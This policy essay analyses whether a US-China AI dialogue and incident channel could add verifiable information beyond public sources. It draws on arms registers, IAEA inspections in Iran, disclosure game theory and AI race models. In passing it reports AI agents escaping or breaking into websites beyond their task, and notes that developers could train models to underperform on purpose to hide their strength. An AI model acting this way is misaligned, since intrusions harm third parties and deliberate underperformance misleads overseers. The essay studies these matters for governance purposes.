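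### Statements that a government can be held to

The UN General Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms after Iraq, which had bought large numbers of foreign weapons, invaded Kuwait in 1990. Since 1993 governments have been able to voluntarily report their yearly exports and imports of seven kinds of major weapon, including tanks, warships and combat aircraft. SIPRI keeps a similar record, the Arms Transfers Database, which goes back to 1950. Its researchers compile it from newspapers, specialist journals, company statements and government documents, including reports to the Register.

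SIPRI's database is usually a better guide than the Register to who has bought what. More than 120 governments reported to the Register each year at its peak in the early 2000s, but participation has since fallen by more than half. China stopped reporting in 1998 to protest the United States' listing of US arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007. SIPRI kept recording Chinese exports during those years, such as the F-7 fighters sold to Pakistan. It also lists missiles that Iran supplied to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, but has not declared to the Register.

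The exporter's and buyer's records can disagree even when neither is hiding anything. An exporter may count an aircraft when ownership transfers, while the buyer counts it when it arrives the following year. The Register also puts missiles and their launchers in the same category, so a total of 100 may mean 100 missiles, or 90 missiles and ten launchers. SIPRI's researchers can often use other sources to resolve these problems. Judged only as a source of data, the Register therefore supports the redundancy argument about as well as any precedent could.

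Unlike an outside estimate, a report to the Register puts a government on record. Suppose SIPRI estimates that a country has exported 40 tanks and its government declares 20. Other governments can ask about the missing 20 and quote the declaration back if the tanks turn up. Without a declaration, the government can simply refuse to comment on SIPRI's estimate. In practice, though, the Register can do little to hold governments to account, because the UN has no inspectors to investigate such differences and there is no penalty for a false report or for silence.

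The IAEA's dealings with Iran show how useful a declaration can be when inspectors can test it. In February 2003 Iran said that it had been developing centrifuges since 1997 from published information and computer simulations, and that it had never tested them with uranium. IAEA experts who visited in June recognised an early European design and judged that Iran could not have got so far without testing the machines with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz that did not fit Iran's declarations. In August 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had since changed its account, saying that the programme had begun in 1985 and that it had obtained drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

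A supplier's records exposed another contradiction. Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without telling the IAEA, and acknowledged this only after the supplying country had confirmed the sale. Inspectors weighed the containers and found 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride missing. Iran blamed leaking valves, but in October 2003 it admitted using the gas to test centrifuges. The IAEA could compare each new explanation with the one before, which it could not have done if Iran had said nothing. But in 2005 the agency concluded that Iran was probably right that most of the enriched particles had arrived on foreign components.

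Public reports led the IAEA to ask about a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples there. By the time it agreed, in August, workers had altered the building considerably, and inspectors warned that this could affect the sampling results. An AI developer could delete its computer logs much faster than Iran could alter a workshop, so an agreement would have to specify in advance which records a developer must keep.

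Barnett's proposal for sharing the locations of major data centres would create similar statements about AI. Each government could compare the other's list with a public map such as Epoch AI's and ask about any site missing from the list. Sales records could help in the same way as the records of Iran's uranium imports, since Nvidia knows how many chips it has legally sold to China. Good public information would make false declarations riskier and honest ones easier to believe. But a secret data centre full of smuggled chips might not appear in any of these sources.

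Reports on internal AI capabilities would be harder to check at first, because there is no public record of unreleased models. Some could be checked later. If Beijing reported in January that a laboratory had a model with a certain score, and the company published the weights in May, American testers could see whether the report had been accurate. A few such checks would show whether Beijing's figures could be trusted for similar models. They would be weaker evidence about its figures for a military system that nobody intended to release.

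## Whether rivals would report honestly, and whether it would help

An official channel can fill gaps in the public record only if governments use it and report honestly, and rivals have obvious reasons to withhold information or lie.

### How silence can force disclosure

Grossman and Milgrom's argument that buyers treat a seller's silence as a bad sign also applies to governments. Suppose a government's AI capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The government can file a report that others can check or say nothing, and it wants to appear as strong as possible.

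If nobody reported, observers would assume that a silent government had the average capability, 50. Any government above 50 would then gain by reporting. The governments still silent would all lie between 0 and 50, so observers would put them at 25. Governments above 25 would then report too, cutting the estimate to 12.5. The estimate would halve at each step and fall below 1 after six steps, so almost every government would eventually report without a treaty requiring it.

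Reporting may also have a cost, because a report that others can check may reveal methods or sites. In *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), the economist Boyan Jovanovic showed that such a cost stops the process early. Suppose it is worth 10 points to the government. If everyone below some level t stays silent, observers put the silent at t/2, and a government exactly at t is indifferent when

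t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

Governments with strength below 20 stay silent, and observers rate them at 10. A rival looking for threats can accept this, because the governments it learns least about are the weakest.

### When the logic fails

If nobody can check the reports, every government will claim to be at 100, so observers will ignore the claims and keep their estimate at 50. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found a partial exception in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). When two parties' interests overlap enough, one can learn something from the other's unverified messages, though usually only roughly. Washington might believe China's warning that one of its AI agents had escaped, because both governments want to avoid an accidental war, but still disbelieve a Chinese test score.

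Some governments would rather look weak. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials threatened sanctions and investigated Chinese companies' chips, so a Chinese laboratory that shows its full strength may be penalized for it. If weakness were as easy to prove as strength, the process would run in the other direction. Governments below 50 would report, observers would estimate the rest at 75, and that estimate would keep rising until almost every government had reported.

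Weakness is much harder to prove than strength. A developer can show that it has a strong model by letting testers run it, but letting them run a weak model doesn't show that it has nothing better, and the developer may have trained that model to do badly.

Observers may also not know how a government wants to look. Suppose half of all governments want to look strong, while the other half want to look weak, can't prove it, and therefore say nothing. Observers' estimate of a silent government, v, then has to be the average of two groups: all the governments that want to look weak, whose average is 50, and the governments below v that want to look strong, whose average is v/2. This gives

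v = (50 + (v/100) × (v/2)) / (1 + v/100), so v ≈ 41.

A government with a strength of 95 that wants to hide it can therefore stay silent and be taken for a 41. Ronald Dye found a similar effect in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Beijing may want customers to think Chinese AI is strong and Washington to think it is weak, so its silence is hard to interpret.

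Accidents are harder still, because in most months a government has none to report, so nobody takes its silence as an admission. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, expects Beijing to hold back. The summary of her interview on Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that after a major security incident Beijing would "shut the door rather than share what happened".

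A government has more reason to admit an accident if it expects others to find out anyway. Suppose it loses 1 unit of reputation by admitting an accident and 4 if it is caught hiding one. Hiding the accident then has a lower expected loss only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Victims, journalists and leakers all raise that chance, so good public information can lead governments to report more honestly through an official channel.

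### What the two governments agreed in September

The current talks on AI between the United States and China began as part of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the two sides met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. There, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, set up an AI dialogue and held its first session.

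Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed, and each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reproduces both accounts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
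| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The U.S. and Chinese texts are almost identical except for the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's account uses "AI". The difference is harmless, but it shows that two governments can leave the same meeting with different accounts of what they agreed.

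Neither text defines what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it's also unclear what kind of notice each side would owe the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the line. The last question matters because finance and trade officials lead the dialogue, and they may struggle to get prompt answers from a military laboratory.

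Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a separate agreement between the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

Bessent gave more detail about the AI talks over the following weeks. In September he mentioned protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for keeping cyber and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York what he expected from the meeting in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports three items:

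- exchanging best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release;
- exchanging best practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology;
- a direct channel through which each side would alert the other to serious incidents.

Bessent didn't mention sharing test scores, counting chips or inspecting data centres. The channel he described would carry methods and warnings, but very little information about how capable either side's models are.

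### What Shenzhen produced in writing and out loud

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two sides agreed, and doesn't mention the incident channel, the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry gave no details or timeline.

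The Americans claimed more when they got home. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He didn't explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

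The scope of that agreement is unclear from Bessent's remarks, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said humans should take part in "any" military decision made by AI, then said that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. A missile defence system that fires by itself would break the broader rule but might comply with the narrower one. VOA reports that no written statement issued after the talks mentioned the agreement.

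After Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House published a written statement that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment Bessent described covers much more than nuclear weapons, but if a Chinese commander broke it, Washington could quote only its own treasury secretary's recollection.

Neither government appears to have published rules for the incident channel by the end of November. The channel may exist confidentially, because governments don't always publish hotline arrangements.

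### How much of this was already public?

Much of what the dialogue would carry is public or could be, so the redundancy argument does fairly well against it.

| Content | Where it stands | Could public sources supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Views on AI's risks and benefits | In both governments' September texts | Mostly, through speeches, laws and policy papers |
| Methods for testing models before release | Bessent's expectation on 10 November | Partly, but seldom how a laboratory applies them to unreleased models |
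| Warnings of serious incidents | In both September texts, without a definition | Sometimes, often late |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's oral account on 20 November | The promise, yes; whether armies keep it, hardly at all |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's oral account on 20 November | Nobody can judge until they have some content |

Washington may have more to learn from Beijing about testing methods than the reverse. CAISI and UK AISI have explained many of their tests in public, while outsiders know little about how Chinese laboratories check their models before staff start using them. A general exchange of best practices might not reveal those checks. The Americans would need to ask what a particular laboratory does and get an answer they could verify.

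Incident warnings offer the clearest gain, mainly because they could arrive before public disclosure. The public learned of one of Anthropic's accidental break-ins three months after it happened. OpenAI's agents also hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, asks how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that such an intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

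A government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident, so a message sent after the victim complained would prove little. An early warning would be more believable, because it would help the victim stop the intrusion, which an attacker would not want. If Washington told Beijing which systems an escaped agent had entered, and did so before China noticed, Chinese engineers could shut the agent out. But this depends on the developer knowing what its agents have done, and OpenAI needed a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

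### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Suppose a better channel worked and each government learned exactly how capable the other was. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) why this might be harmful. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is

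score = c − s.

The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precautions. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a safe win by another team is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They found that the danger increases as the teams learn more, and that it can also increase with more enmity or more teams.

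An example with two teams, total enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2 shows why. A team that knows only its own capability takes precautions equal to half of it, so a team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75. If that team wins, the chance of disaster is 25%.

If that team also knows its rival's capability, its precautions depend only on the gap between them. Suppose the rival is at 1.4, 0.1 behind the leader. If the leader took precautions of more than 0.1, the rival could win by taking almost none, so the leader takes only 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. But if the rival is at 0.3, it can't win even without any precautions, so the leader can take full precautions and there is no danger. Openness therefore makes a race much more dangerous when the teams are close and much safer when one is far ahead.

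Averaging over all possible gaps shows which effect is larger. Governments usually know roughly what their own developers can do, so the relevant comparison is between knowing only their own capability and knowing their rival's as well.

| Range of capabilities (μ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 23% |
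| 0 to 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, openness reduces the risk. When losing is bad but far better than a disaster, a team that is behind has less reason to gamble, so the leader can be more careful. However, when enmity is below 1 and both capabilities are known, there are several stable outcomes. The table assumes the one in which the leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the rival to overtake it. In the least careful one, the risk in the last row is 67%, so openness increases the risk.

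### When information calms a race

In this model even the smallest lead in score guarantees victory, but real races involve luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, accounts for this by varying how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. It again compares unknown, private and public capabilities. More decisive races were usually more dangerous. When capabilities were revealed, teams that found they were far apart competed less, while teams that found they were close cut corners. The first effect can be larger, so the earlier result does not hold for every race.

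In the two-team model, the effect of sharing capability figures depends on how decisive a lead is. Suppose enmity is total, capabilities run from 0 to 1, and a team's chance of winning is 50% plus the difference in scores, so that a lead of 0.1 raises it to 60%. If both capabilities are known, the more capable team takes precautions of 0.5 plus a third of the gap in capability, and the other team takes 0.5 minus a third of the gap. Two equal teams therefore both choose 0.5, whereas they would choose zero if any lead won the race. The average risk is about 46% whether or not the teams know each other's capability, so sharing capability figures does little harm or good in a race like this.

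For the United States and China, the answer depends on the size of the American lead and on how much advantage a small lead gives. If Washington is comfortably ahead and both governments know it, accurate figures should make it easier for American developers to take their time. But if the channel revealed that an unreleased Chinese model was nearly level with the best American one, American developers would take fewer precautions, judging by both models of the race. Governments would have to decide whether to share the figures before knowing which situation they would reveal. Public sources carry the same risk, since a leaderboard that makes the race look closer than it is could also lead developers to take fewer precautions.

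Both models also omit important factors. The race has one finish line, and each team's capability is fixed, so no team can respond to bad news by building more data centres. The teams also cannot make agreements.

### Sharing facts about safety

In both models, the teams choose their precautions without seeing each other's. Suppose two teams with enmity of 0.5 are 0.1 apart and any lead is enough to win. The leader takes precautions of 0.2 at most, so the chance of disaster is at least 80%. If both took precautions of 0.8, the leader would still win, because equal precautions lower both scores by the same amount, and the risk of disaster would be 20%. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and the rival's from 0.1 to 0.4.

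The obstacle is that the rival could cheat by cutting its precautions to just under 0.7, which would win it the race and almost 0.7 instead of 0.4. The leader would therefore want to see what precautions the rival was taking, early enough to react. It could learn this from checkable facts about testing, security and the handling of accidents, but not from capability figures.

Sharing safety methods might help even if neither side could check the other. Bessent's exchange of testing practices is an example. If a better method halved the speed a team gave up for each unit of precaution, the leader in this example could take 0.4 units of precaution instead of 0.2. The benefit would shrink if developers used the better method to move faster, a possibility the model excludes because it holds capability fixed.

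Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's result strengthens the case for starting with safety, because it means nobody can be sure in advance whether sharing capability figures will calm the race. But governments can't completely separate safety from capabilities. A laboratory that reports new precautions against a model that can attack power grids also reveals that it has such a model or expects to have one soon.

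### Fear that does not follow the gap

Both race models assume that governments update their beliefs when they get accurate figures. Qian argues that many Americans don't. She uses the name "but China" bundle for the usual arguments that China is catching up or winning. She sorts six of them into three about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about its use (commercialisation, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy).

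Each argument starts from something true. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. China's surveillance state collects huge amounts of data, but developers now depend more on specialised training data, which Chinese laboratories often have to buy.

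In Qian's view, people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. Their fear of losing then leads them to pick out evidence that confirms the fear. If she is right, neither public scores nor official reports would make Washington feel safe enough to slow down, because no lead would ever seem large enough.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* offers a less psychological explanation, which is that companies have promoted the idea of a race since 2017 to win contracts and avoid regulation. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Some of the people making these arguments probably believe them. But if these interests sustain the fear, a more accurate estimate of China's lag won't remove the interests.

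The best reply to Qian is that a government can know the gap precisely and still have good reasons to worry. A Chinese model that is six months behind can break into a poorly defended network, and Bessent argues that American laboratories need to stay ahead because attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models. The gap also describes only released models, so a careful official has to allow for unreleased ones. An official channel could help with that second worry.

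Measuring a lead in months can hide other strengths too. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, written before Qian's essay, Graham Webster of Stanford University points out that some things can be done only with American models and others only with Chinese ones. A company that wants to run a strong model on its own computers, without needing the developer's permission, may find that a Chinese model is the best choice. This gives China a real advantage in influencing the software that other countries use, though Qian can answer that it has little to do with how fast American laboratories can safely go.

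Trump's behaviour in November gives each side some support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the summit that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks, which suggests that a leader's view of the gap affects policy. After the summit Trump said that the United States was leading and China was second, and that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He was willing to discuss guardrails while he believed the United States was ahead, but his government's new restrictions on China's access to AI chips took effect on the day he met Xi.
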